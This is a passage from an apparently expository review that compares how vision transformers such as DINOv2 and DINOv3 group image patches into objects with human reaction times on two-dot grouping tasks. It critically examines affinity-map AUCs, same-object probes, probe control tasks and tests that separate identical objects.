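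The same-object advantage is still modest on a single trial. A random same-object response was faster than a random different-object response 59% of the time for close dots and 55% for far ones, not much above the 54% estimated for the rectangle task. Averaging each trial's response times over its roughly 18 students raises the figures to 71% for close dots and 62% for far ones.

The two-dot task has a weakness that the rectangle task avoids. The correct response on a same-object trial is always "same", so people might respond faster on these trials because they decide "same" faster than "different", whatever they are looking at. Adeli and colleagues randomised which hand pressed which button, which rules out a difference in hand speed but doesn't rule out a difference in decision speed. The students also showed no overall preference for either answer, but they could still have chosen one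 faster than the other.

The effect of distance is better evidence of grouping. A bias towards answering "same" would speed up close and far trials equally, so it can't explain why people took longer when the dots were far apart on one object. Poorer vision away from the centre of gaze can't easily explain it either, since that should also have slowed the far trials on different objects.

### What the affinity maps show

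Adeli and colleagues gave the same photographs to frozen networks, took the affinity map of the patch under the centre dot, and ran the threshold sweep against the outline of the central object. They averaged the rates over all trials. In the ViT-Base version of DINOv3, the AUC rose with depth across the 12 layers, so tokens from later layers better separated the central object from the rest of the picture. The 12 attention heads of the last layer gave similar curves, which suggests that the structure is spread across the heads.

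This procedure does not train on object labels or human responses, and it uses the outlines only to mark which patches count as correct. The affinity AUC is therefore evidence about the network before any readout, which makes it the more important result here. However, two features of the score make a high value easier to get than it may seem.

First, the score treats every patch outside the object as a wrong answer, and many of those patches are background. Suppose the front dog covers 40 of 196 patches, the rear dog covers 30 and the grass covers the other 126. A network that represents all dog patches identically and grass differently can't tell the two dogs apart, but it still scores well. It ties on every comparison with the rear dog and wins every comparison with the grass. Ties count as half, so its AUC is (126 + 15) / 156, or about 0.90.

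Nearness can also inflate the score, because the score doesn't use displacement matching. The central objects are large enough to hold a dot 6 degrees from the centre, so patches near the centre dot have a good chance of lying on the same object. For example, an object could be half a disc with a radius of 8 degrees, with the dot in the middle of its straight edge. The students' screen measured 30 by 22 degrees, so a photograph that filled it would cover 660 square degrees. The object would cover about 100 of these. Of the 560 outside it, 100 would be in the missing half of the disc, at the same distances from the dot as the object, and the other 460 would be farther away than any part of the object. A network that measured only distance would score (460 + 50) / 560, or 0.91, even though the dot is at the object's edge.

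It is unclear how much of DINOv3's score comes from nearness. In *Objects as Addresses*, distance alone gave an AUC of 0.79 for patches on objects of one category. When patch pairs were matched for displacement, whole-token similarity reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks. That comparison is much harder because it excludes the background and other categories as well as nearness. But it suggests that a high affinity AUC mostly reflects how well a network separates an object from its surroundings, and much less how well it separates two similar objects.

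However, nearness is a poor explanation for the rise over layers. The photographs, outlines and distances are the same at every layer, so a network that tracked only distance could produce the rise only by tracking distance more closely in deeper layers. It's more likely that attention gradually brings in information from the rest of the object.

A cleaner test would use the dots themselves, comparing the centre patch of each photograph with the patch under the same-object dot and with the patch under the different-object dot at the same distance. This would control for distance and most of the background without any training, but not for direction. The effective sample is small, though, because the four trials for each photograph share a centre patch. The 1,020 trials therefore yield only 255 different affinity maps.

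Adeli and colleagues did test a trained readout on these dot positions. They generated about 30,000 further trials from other COCO photographs and used them to train a small network to answer "same" or "different" from the two tokens under the dots. With DINOv3's tokens, the network was correct on 91.9% of the 1,020 human trials, slightly more often than the students. Distance can't explain that result, but the network had about 30,000 labelled examples to learn from, and it could also answer "different" whenever the dots were on different kinds of things, such as a cat and a sofa.

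### Predicting how long people take

To compare the networks with people's reaction times, Adeli and colleagues trained another readout to predict the students' average time on each trial from the tokens under the two dots. They trained it on 90% of the trials and tested it on the remaining 10%, rotating the split until every trial had been tested. With DINOv3's tokens, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.348 with the human times.

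That correlation looks low partly because the human times are noisy. When Adeli and colleagues split the students into two random halves, the average times of the halves correlated at 0.42. They call this the noise ceiling and divide each network's correlation by it. After this division, DINOv3 scores 0.83, the highest of the nine networks they tested, and the lowest score is 0.47.

A score of 0.83 means that the readout predicts one half of the students 83% as well as the other half does. The readout captures less than 83% of what there is to predict, because the other half of the students is also a noisy predictor. Under the standard model of measurement error, the true average times for each trial would correlate with half of the students at about 0.65, the square root of 0.42. DINOv3's readout reaches a little over half of that correlation.

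The predicted times show the same-object advantage and an effect of distance on same-object trials only. The readout was trained on human times, which were faster on same-object trials, so it needed only some clue in the tokens as to which trials those were to reproduce the advantage. The advantage is therefore not evidence of structure before a readout, and these results do not prove that DINOv3 groups as people do. The readout is also large relative to its training data, with more than a million weights in its first layer and about 918 trials in each round of training. However, a much simpler linear readout preserved the ranking of the networks.

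Correlations within a single condition are more informative. All same-close trials have the same correct answer and nearly the same distance between the dots, so neither can explain why some are slower than others. DINOv3's predictions correlated with human response times at 0.43 in that condition, 0.37 in same-far, 0.35 in different-close and 0.32 in different-far. The tokens therefore contain some information about what makes a particular judgment hard for people.

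That information doesn't have to be about object membership. A token could encode that its patch lies near an edge or on an unusual texture, and a readout could learn that such patches slow people down. Even the network with the lowest score, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, reached 0.33 on same-close trials and 0.20 on different-far ones. There may also be leakage between training and testing. Adeli and colleagues describe splitting the data by trial, and if trials from one photograph fell in both the training and test sets, the readout could have learned that a certain centre patch goes with slow responses.

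The strongest link between affinity and human grouping comes from comparing the nine networks. The AUC of their affinity maps, which involves no human data, correlated at 0.95 with their score for predicting human times. With the linear readout, the correlation was 0.917. Networks whose patches were better organised by object therefore tended to have tokens that better predicted people's times.

This comparison covers only nine networks, though, and several are related. Three are successive generations of DINO, and a fourth is a convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3. A network with better representations overall could also score higher on both measures without one causing the other. Adeli and colleagues' Gram alignment experiment makes a causal link more plausible, because it changed patch similarities directly and improved the prediction of human response times.

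### Does attention spread through the object?

None of these correlations explains why a far dot takes longer than a close one on the same object. A long-standing proposal is that attention starts at the first dot and spreads through the object until it reaches the second. Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, tested several versions of this idea with line drawings. The most successful was their growth-cone model, in which attention spreads faster where the object is wider. At each point, the model finds the largest circle that fits inside the outline and moves by about one circle per step, so it crosses a broad body in a few steps but needs many more for a thin tail.

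Each step corresponded to about 22 to 24 milliseconds of human reaction time. For scrambled drawings that people couldn't easily recognise, the model explained 58% of the variation in reaction times between dot positions, compared with about 8% for straight-line distance.

Jeurissen and colleagues also adapted the rectangle task of Egly and colleagues, using broad and narrow bars. The same-object advantage peaked 344 milliseconds after the cue for broad bars and 463 milliseconds for narrow ones, as expected if attention needs more steps to travel along a narrow bar. With colour pictures of animals and vehicles, however, the growth-cone model did no better than competing models. It uses only an object's outline, ignoring colour, texture and internal contours, and includes no information about what particular things, such as a lemur's tail, look like.

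Before the 2026 experiment, Adeli and Ahn's group used affinity maps, which show how similar one patch is to every other, to extend the idea to photographs. Their model spreads attention along the similarities between patches in a pretrained network. A short early version, *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans*, compared the keys of patches in the last layer of DINO. The model starts from the patch under the centre dot and adds the patches whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold. It then averages the affinity maps of all the patches in the region, adds the patches most similar to the region as a whole, and repeats the process with a lower threshold, always keeping the region in one piece. The predicted reaction time is the number of steps the region takes to reach the second dot.

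On same-object trials, the model took more steps to reach far dots than close ones, and 42 students also took longer to respond to far dots. This is weak evidence for the model, because a region that grows outward in one piece will usually reach close dots first, whatever the network represents. The full version, *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), used a harder test, predicting individual trials. The correlation between the model's predictions and human times reached 0.252. This is lower than the later readout's 0.348, but the spreading model was not trained on human times or on the task, so its success depends much more directly on the network's own similarities. The model also wrongly predicted slower responses to far dots on different objects, where distance has little effect on people's times.

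A rival account holds that grouping takes time because the visual system is recurrent, as Peters and Kriegeskorte argued. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent convolutional network to decide whether two dots lay on the same outline shape. After training on 340,000 labelled shapes, the network reached 98% accuracy. Its activity began at the dots and gradually spread until it filled the object, even though its training didn't include filling in shapes.

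Goetschalckx and colleagues measured the network's reaction time by adding up its uncertainty about its answer over all time steps. This measure was higher when the dots were farther apart, when they lay in narrow regions and when the path between them was curved. It correlated at 0.31 with human times from an earlier experiment on same-object trials, again without training on human times. But the network learned to group from labels, so it shows how a system could group over time, not whether grouping arises without being taught. Goetschalckx and colleagues left vision transformers out of the comparison, partly because transformers have no dynamics from which to derive a reaction time.

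A later recurrent model predicts human response times on the two-dot photographs better. In *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026) trained a network to spread activity at four spatial scales, so that activity crosses wide regions faster than narrow ones. On same-object trials, the network explained 15% of the variation in human times, compared with 7% for the type of recurrent network that Goetschalckx and colleagues used. The growth-cone model explained 16%, and noise in the data limits any model to about 24%. However, Mollard and colleagues gave their network filled silhouettes of the objects instead of the photographs. Activity only had to spread through an object that was already outlined, whereas DINOv3 had to separate the object from the rest of the scene.

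Attention also may not spread step by step through familiar objects. At a Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Using deep networks to re-imagine object-based attention and perception* (2024), Papale, Self and Roelfsema described recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The increase in activity spread gradually through the attended object when the stimuli were simple, but when the objects were recognisable it reached different neurons at different times without following a step-by-step order. The gradual spread returned when the researchers mixed parts of two objects, which made local information unreliable. Recognition may therefore let the brain group distant parts of an object in ordinary photographs without passing through everything in between. An affinity map also relates distant patches directly, and a model that spreads attention through the map may add steps that people don't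 need.

In a feedforward transformer, depth can stand in for time. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested this with VGGT, a transformer whose relevant part has 24 layers, on a task of spotting the odd one out among three-dimensional shapes. For each trial, the researchers found the earliest layer at which the correct answer appeared and then stayed the same. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials where this layer came earliest and up to 4.2 seconds on those where it came later. The correlation was 0.80 across groups of trials, but only 0.16 after the researchers controlled for the model's confidence. For the two-dot photographs, the equivalent would be the layer at which the centre patch becomes more similar to the same-object dot than to the different-object dot. If later layers went with slower human responses, this would link people's grouping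 times to a network's own similarities without a trained readout.

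## Can a probe tell whether two patches lie on the same object?

A trained probe can learn which dimensions of a token matter, so it may detect that two patches lie on the same object when cosine similarity does not. Li and colleagues tested this with their same-object probe, mostly on DINOv2-Large, which has 24 layers.

Their photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with outlined objects. At the resolution they used, each photograph has 37 × 37 patches. They drew 64 of these at random, which makes 2,016 pairs, and gave the probe the two tokens of each pair along with the correct answer. They made 16 passes through the data, drawing new patches each time, and trained a separate probe for each layer.

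### What each form of the probe can detect

Li and colleagues compared several formulas, each suited to a different way a network might store object membership. In all of them, $x$ and $y$ are the two tokens, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ gives a probability.

The linear probe gives each patch a score of its own and adds the two:

$$\sigma\left(w^\top x + w^\top y + b\right)$$

This formula can't express a relation between patches. Suppose patches on the front dog score $s_F$ and patches on the rear dog score $s_R$. Two front-dog patches total $2s_F$, two rear-dog patches total $2s_R$, and a mixed pair totals $s_F + s_R$, which is halfway between, so no threshold can put both same-dog pairs above the mixed pair. A linear probe can still beat chance by learning, for instance, that patches of sky often share an object with another patch because sky covers so much of a photograph.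 If the linear probe had matched the other probes, that would have shown that the task could be done without comparing patches.

The diagonal probe multiplies the two tokens entry by entry and gives each product a learned weight:

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b\Big)$$

This probe would do best if the network stored object membership in a few particular entries of the token. The full quadratic probe introduced earlier, $\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$, can also use combinations of entries because of its projections. Li and colleagues set $W_2 = S W_1$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are +1 or −1, so agreement along a direction can count either for or against "same object".

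A toy example shows what such a probe gains over cosine similarity. Suppose each token has three entries. The first encodes brownness, and the second minus the third is +1 on the front dog and −1 on the rear dog. The front dog's ear is (5, 3, 2), its shoulder is (5, 7, 6) and the rear dog's shoulder is (5, 6, 7). The ear's cosine similarity is 0.90 with the front dog's shoulder and 0.88 with the rear dog's. A quadratic probe that projects both tokens onto the direction (0, 1, −1) and multiplies the results gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the same-dog pair and 1 × (−1) = −1 for the different-dog pair.

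The pointwise probes label each patch separately and compare the labels afterwards:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c x + b), \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c y + b), \qquad p^\top q = \sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

In one version, the labels are categories. If the probe assigns a 90% probability of "dog" to a patch on each of two dogs, the score is at least 0.81, and the probe treats the two dogs as one object. If this version performed best, that would mean category explains the whole result. In the other version, the labels are slots for individual objects. If that version performed best, it would suggest that each token contains something like an identifier for its object.

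From the middle layers onward, the full quadratic probe beat all the others. Li and colleagues conclude that the network represents object membership as a relation between patches, spreads it across many dimensions, and distinguishes individual objects as well as categories. The linear probe's failure strongly supports the first conclusion, because a sum can't express the relation. The evidence for the other two is weaker. The slot version had only ten slots and a more complicated training procedure, borrowed from an object detector, so it may have lost because it is harder to train. The category version learned only to name categories, while the quadratic probe learned from same-object labels and could also use how close together two patches are. Its advantage over the category version may therefore not come from telling individual objects apart.

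### Which pairs the 90% covers

The quadratic probe was most accurate at layer 18, where it was correct on 90.2% of pairs. Most pairs in a photograph lie on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is already correct 72.6% of the time. The trained probe cuts the error rate from 27.4% to 9.8%, which removes about 64% of the baseline's errors. (Other networks scored between 76.3% and 88.8%, depending on their training and size.)

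A harder baseline to beat is a single threshold on the distance between two patches, which is 77.2% accurate. The quadratic probe makes 57% fewer errors than this baseline. Li and colleagues say the baseline captures the statistics of the dataset, which suggests distance in the image, but they define it by the distance between patch embeddings. It is therefore unclear how well distance in the image alone would do.

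Cosine similarity also did worse than the quadratic probe, but the comparison was unfair because Li and colleagues trained only the constant $b$ and left the scale of the similarity fixed. Training $b$ pushes the average predicted probability towards the true share of same-object pairs, 27.4%. If the average cosine were 0.3, $b$ would settle near −1.27, and the probe would predict "same" only for a cosine above 1.27. No cosine exceeds 1, so the probe would predict "different" every time, however well cosine similarity distinguished same-object pairs from the others.

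The choice of pairs matters more than the choice of baseline. *Objects as Addresses* reconstructed the ADE20K procedure and found that only 1.0% of the pairs come from two objects of the same category, so a probe that merged every such pair would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. On photographs from another dataset, with pairs chosen by the same rule, knowing only whether two patches share a category gives an AUC of 0.948. The 90.2% is good evidence that a simple formula can separate a dog from the grass or from a sofa, but almost no evidence that it can separate two dogs.

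Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, trained the same kind of probe, quadratic with a 32-dimensional comparison, on all pairs of object patches but scored it only on pairs from the same category. The AUC was 0.833 for DINOv2 and 0.871 for DINOv3, so a probe trained on mixed pairs does much better than chance on these hard pairs. But the study did not match same-object and different-object pairs for distance. Nearness alone reached an AUC of 0.79 on same-category pairs from COCO, so it could account for much of these scores.

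### Two identical red cars

Photographs rarely contain objects that look exactly alike, so Li and colleagues composed an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. They applied the trained quadratic probe to this image at each layer of DINOv2-Large. In the early layers, a patch on a car scored highly with anything that looked similar, including the boat's red hull. In the middle layers, it scored highly mostly with patches on the same car. In the later layers, the high scores spread to all the red cars.

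The scores were easier to follow in a simpler image of two identical cars and a boat. Before layer 12, pairs of patches that spanned the two cars correctly scored close to 0. But pairs within one car scored only around 0.5 in the early layers, so the probe could not yet group a car's own patches. With depth, the scores within each car moved towards 1, but so did the scores between the cars, and by the last layer many pairs that spanned the two cars scored close to 1. As depth increases, the network seems to get better at grouping an object's patches but worse at telling objects apart, with the best compromise somewhere in the middle layers.

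Li and colleagues attribute this to position. Two identical patches start with the same content and differ only in their position vectors. Without those vectors, they would produce the same query, the same attention weights over all other patches and therefore the same output at every layer. When Li and colleagues trained linear probes to decode each patch's coordinates, the error rose markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the network uses position to distinguish similar objects and then discards it in favour of category.

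This explanation also weakens the evidence for objects. If position is what separates the two cars, the middle layers may represent only where each patch is, and the probe may have learned that distant patches usually lie on different objects. The same doubt applies to another experiment by Li and colleagues, which used four identical cars, each aligned to the patch grid in the same way. For every patch on car A, they subtracted its token from the matching token on cars B, C and D. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, which they took as a sign of a compact code for object identity.

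Position alone would produce the same clusters, even if the network did not represent which patches belong to the same car. Suppose each token were the patch's appearance plus a vector that changes linearly with its position. Subtracting the tokens of matching patches would cancel the appearance and leave a vector that depends only on the offset between the two cars. That offset is the same for a wheel as for a door, so every patch on car B would give the same difference, and the same goes for C and D.

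The tokens of related networks retain information about position. *INSID3* (2026), which segments images using a frozen DINOv3, removes a positional component from the tokens because otherwise patches at similar positions match each other across unrelated photographs.

The late merging may also be specific to tokens. *Objects as Addresses* found attention heads in late layers that still distinguish identical copies of a zebra, so the network may still carry the distinction even when the probe can't detect it.

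### Does the network use what the probe finds?

To study the signal itself, Li and colleagues assumed that each token is a sum of two parts:

$$h(x_t) = f(x_t, c) + b(x_t)$$

Here $f$ contains the features of patch $x_t$ in its context $c$, such as texture and shape, and $b$ contains only the information about which other patches it belongs with. If this assumption holds, experimenters can change one part without changing the other. In practice, they obtained the binding part by multiplying the token by the probe's learned matrix, so it also includes anything else that helped the probe in training, such as category and position.

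Li and colleagues first tested whether attention follows the signal. Using the image with two identical cars, they compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights between the same patches at the next. In two middle layers the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, which means the scores and weights shared about 3% and 4% of their variation. They expected a modest figure, since attention serves many purposes besides grouping. But nearby patches may attract more attention and also score higher on the probe, and the correlation doesn't control for distance. The correlation was statistically significant, but all the pairs came from a single image.

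An intervention can give stronger evidence than a correlation. At layer 18, Li and colleagues shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image, so that a patch on the dog might receive the binding part of a patch on the grass. In a separate experiment, they used the true outlines to move each patch's binding part towards the average for its object. After each change, they retrained a linear readout for semantic segmentation, which labels patches by category, and for instance segmentation, which separates individual objects. They scored both tasks by mean intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area that either covers.

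| Change to the binding part | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Shuffled, ratio 0.5 | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| Shuffled, ratio 1 | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

Full shuffling lowered the semantic segmentation score by 4.9 points (11%) and the instance segmentation score by 7.0 points (20%). The larger drop in instance segmentation would be expected if the binding part helps to separate individual objects. The DINO loss, for which lower is better, also rose by 9%. Li and colleagues infer that the signal helps the network meet its training objective.

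A comparison with an equally large disturbance elsewhere in the token is missing. Moving any substantial part of a token to the wrong patch is likely to damage segmentation and could also raise the training loss. To show that the binding part is special, moving it would need to have a larger effect than moving a random part of the same size. *Objects as Addresses* included a control of this kind for its own edits, changing a query by the same amount in random directions.

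The injection results are harder to interpret than the shuffling results. The experimenters used the true outlines to change the tokens, which partly supplied the answer to the task, so it is surprising that instance segmentation improved by only 1.9 points. Two objects of the same category may have similar average binding parts, or the linear readout may have been too simple to use the added information. Full replacement also slightly lowered the semantic score, which suggests that the binding part contained useful detail about individual patches.

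Li and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They call the clean split into features and binding a simplification and write that they did not establish a causal relationship between object binding and performance on later tasks. In the abstract, they nevertheless write that the signal "actively guides attention", a stronger claim than a correlation of 0.2 in one image can support. They also limit their claims to patches. Several of the same researchers later pointed out in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* that knowing which patches belong together is not enough to know which features belong together.

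### The signal fades with distance

An overall accuracy also hides how the probe performs on different parts of an object. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, the independent researcher Mayank Singal took pairs of patches on one object and measured how the probe's probability of answering "same" changed with the distance between them. It fell steadily and then levelled off. Singal described the curve with the formula

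$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance in patches. The first term is a local signal that fades, and $\lambda$ is the distance over which it shrinks to 37% of its size. The constant $c$ is a floor, the probability that remains however far apart the patches are.

For an early layer of DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the fitted $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ was about 0.43. The measured probability was 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The following curve uses $a = 0.37$, an illustrative value chosen here to roughly match these two probabilities.

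| Distance in patches | Local term | Floor | Probability of "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The local term halves about every four patches. By a distance of ten patches, the probability of "same object" falls below one half for two patches that do share an object, so the probe assigns a higher probability to "different". A dog that fills much of the photograph would contain many such pairs.

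The probe does worse on large objects mostly because their patches are farther apart. On ADE20K, its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. Size itself seems to matter little. For pairs 6 to 10 patches apart, DINOv3's probability was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all four size groups that Singal compared.

Singal repeated the measurement with a full bilinear probe, a probe that weights the product of each pair of entries (the diagonal form above, which Singal calls linear), and a small neural network. All three showed the decline in both DINOv2 and DINOv3, but its size varied greatly. In DINOv3, the probability fell by 0.19 between near and far pairs with the bilinear probe and by 0.44 with the neural network. In DINOv2, the bilinear probe showed the largest fall. Singal therefore treats the existence of the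 decline, but not any particular length, as a property of the network.

Even that conclusion may be too strong, because all three probes learned from labels in which nearby patches are more likely to share an object. Singal balanced the number of same-object and different-object pairs in training but not their distances. If the tokens contain position, training would have rewarded each probe for predicting "same" for nearby patches. Agreement among the three would then reflect their shared training data. Training the probes on same-object and different-object pairs matched for distance would test this.

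Singal also examined particular kinds of pair:

- Two objects of one category were harder to separate than two objects of different categories. The probe's accuracy on such pairs was 13.5 points lower in DINOv2 and 12.5 points lower in DINOv3, at the layer where each gap was largest. The gap remained at 12.6 points after matching for distance and 13.1 after matching for object size.
- A patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, and a patch on the rest of the mug counted as the same object as often as two patches within the whole. The labels taught the probe to use whole objects, so this shows that parts don't stand in its way, and not that the network prefers wholes.
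- Partly hidden objects seemed to do 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones. The difference vanished after matching for size, because hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. The same kind of matching left the category gap intact, which makes that gap more credible.

A classifier based on cosine similarity, with a properly tuned threshold, had a smaller category gap than the trained probe, at 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal argues that the probe must therefore detect a relation that goes beyond similar features. A simpler explanation is that most different-object pairs in ordinary scenes also differ in category, so a probe trained on them learns to rely on category more heavily than cosine similarity does and makes more mistakes when the category is the same. The probe's larger gap may therefore be due more to its training than to the network.

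### Is the floor more than false alarms?

A floor of 0.43 sounds like evidence that the network links distant parts of an object. Whether it is depends on how often the probe answers "same" for patches that are equally far apart but lie on different objects. These answers are false alarms, and the useful quantity is the difference between the two rates at each distance:

$$P(\text{same} \mid \text{one object}, d) - P(\text{same} \mid \text{two objects}, d)$$

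A rate of 0.44 for same-object pairs 20 patches apart reflects real information about objects if the false-alarm rate at that distance is 0.10, but not if the false-alarm rate is also 0.44. Singal reports the same-object rate by distance, but not the false-alarm rate. The paper describes the floor as far above chance at some layers, but the chance level can't be determined without the false-alarm rate.

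A good overall score can't show that the probe detects more than distance. The imaginary network described earlier, which measured only distance, had an AUC of 0.90, and its scores would also fall with distance and then level off. The real probe reached an AUC of 0.85 on CLIP, and its curve had a similar shape.

The category gap rules out a probe that responds only to distance. At matched distances, the probe produced more false alarms for two objects of the same category than for two objects of different categories, so it must have used information related to category. Two patches on the same dog always share the category "dog", so the floor is probably higher than the false-alarm rate for a dog and a sofa.

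It is much less clear that the floor exceeds the false-alarm rate for two dogs. If the two are equal, the floor reflects only category detection and does not help tell the dogs apart. Singal leans towards this reading and describes the floor as a semantic component that tracks class. The floor and the category gap also tended to rise and fall together across four layers of each network, but four layers are too few to establish a link.

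The floor is also uncertain in the deeper layers because too few pairs of patches were far enough apart to show where the curve levels off. In DINOv2, the fitted floor fell from 0.53 early in the network to almost zero at the output, while $\lambda$ grew from about 7 to nearly 16 patches. Pairs more than about 17 patches apart were rare, and at that distance a local term with a $\lambda$ of 16 has lost less than two thirds of its size. Singal presents the differences between layers as preliminary.

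### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers who study language models met a similar problem earlier. A probe may succeed because the network represents something, or because the probe learned the task from its labels. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the control task gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. No language model could have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

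They applied this to ELMo, a language model. A linear probe was correct on 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was correct on 97.3% of real tags and 92.8% of random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real tags doesn't distinguish the two probes, even though the neural network could have memorised nearly all of them.

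Their experiment with pairs of words is closer to the same-object probe. They trained a bilinear probe, which has the same basic form as the quadratic probe for patches, to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. It scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, widened the difference from 6.6 to 16.7 points. A bilinear probe still reached 79.9% when an untrained network replaced the layers that combine information across words. A probe's simple formula therefore does not guarantee that its accuracy is due to the network. The main version of Li and colleagues' probe learns a matrix with more than a million entries, although they penalise large weights to keep it simple.

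*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tasks are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe scored 74.5% on random tags and so looked less selective than its rivals, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that the pretrained network can itself make random labels easier to learn, so high accuracy on them isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed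 to describe the labels given the representation, which penalises a probe that needs many parameters or examples.

A direct copy of the language control would be too easy to pass in vision. In language, the same words occur in training and test sentences, so a probe can memorise their labels. Exact image patches almost never recur, so a probe trained on random labels for individual patches would fall to chance on new photographs, and every same-object probe would look highly selective. Category and position do recur across photographs, so a useful control has to let the probe exploit them and measure how well it performs using them.

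A recent study of language models shows one way to control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed a model's internal states at steps in its written reasoning to predict which states would lead to a correct answer. Early steps succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a step's position. The researchers therefore trained one control on a fixed random label for each position and another on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC.

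The equivalent for patches would shuffle the "same" and "different" labels among pairs with the same displacement. The probe could still learn that near pairs usually share an object, but nothing else about objects. Another option is to train the probe on outlines taken from a different photograph. These outlines would have realistic shapes and sizes, so nearness and position would help as much as before, but the contents of the patches would be unrelated to the labels. If a probe reached 80% on these outlines, only the remaining ten points of the 90.2% would need to be explained by what the network represents.

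Li and colleagues, Geusen and Konukoglu, and Singal report neither a control task of this kind nor an untrained network. The closest substitute in Li and colleagues' study is the masked autoencoder, on which the same probe reached only 76.3%. That suggests the architecture and the probe can't produce 90.2% on their own. But Geusen and Konukoglu trained a masked autoencoder on COCO, and on same-category pairs their probe scored about the same on it (0.836) as on DINOv2 (0.833). A low score may therefore reflect the probe's training or the choice of pairs, and doesn't prove that the information is absent.

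In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the quadratic probe on pictures of two identical blobs, then tested it on versions in which they had rotated or rearranged the patches to break up the outlines. Accuracy was generally lower on the scrambled pictures but stayed far above the 50.1% baseline, so much of the probe's success didn't depend on an intact object. *Objects as Addresses*, which trains no probe, also checks its measure on an untrained network, where same-object and different-object pairs get almost the same score.

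## Can networks tell apart two objects of the same kind?

Two zebras in one photograph share a category, a texture and usually a setting, so telling them apart requires representing each as a separate object. Affinity maps and same-object probes rarely test this, because most of their cross-object pairs consist of an object and either the background or something of another kind. *Objects as Addresses*, a study by researchers in Montréal, tests it directly on eight frozen transformers.

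### Matching category and displacement

In every test pair, both patches lie on objects of the same category. For example, the patches of a same-object pair lie on one zebra, while those of a cross-object pair lie on two zebras in the same photograph. The researchers also include equal numbers of both kinds of pair at every displacement (displacement matching). The kind of pair therefore can't be inferred from the distance and direction between the patches, or from a contrast between object and background.

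Displacement matching lowers the AUC for nearness alone from 0.79 to chance. Restricting pairs to one category matters just as much, since pairs from two objects of the same category made up only 1.0% of the total in the reconstruction of Li and colleagues' test. Easier pairs can also lead researchers to select the wrong part of a network. When the researchers tested DINOv2 with pairs like those of Li and colleagues, the best score came from a head in layer 11 that responded to both buses in a photograph. A head in layer 9 scored 0.82 without displacement matching and only 0.63 with it.

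The researchers used 102 photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset of labelled everyday scenes, to choose a layer and head for each measure, then applied those choices unchanged to 101 other VOC photographs and 1,414 from COCO. A ViT-Base has 144 heads, so one could score well on the first set by luck, but that luck wouldn't carry over to new photographs. For DINOv2, they selected the same head in all 1,000 random re-splits of the VOC photographs. Each photograph contributes one AUC with equal weight, however many pairs it contains.

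### Heads separate individuals better than tokens do

Within each head, the researchers compared patches by the cosine similarity of their queries, keys and values. They also used the score between one patch's query and the other's key, and the resulting attention weight, averaging each over both directions. They call the four measures that involve queries or keys "routing". As a baseline, they compared whole tokens. The table gives the AUC on the held-out photographs, using the best of the four routing measures for each network.

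| Network | Tokens, VOC | Values, VOC | Best routing measure, VOC | Best routing measure, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.644 | 0.623 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.795 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.584 | 0.605 | 0.791 | 0.732 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.810 | 0.765 |
| MAE | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.812 | 0.765 |
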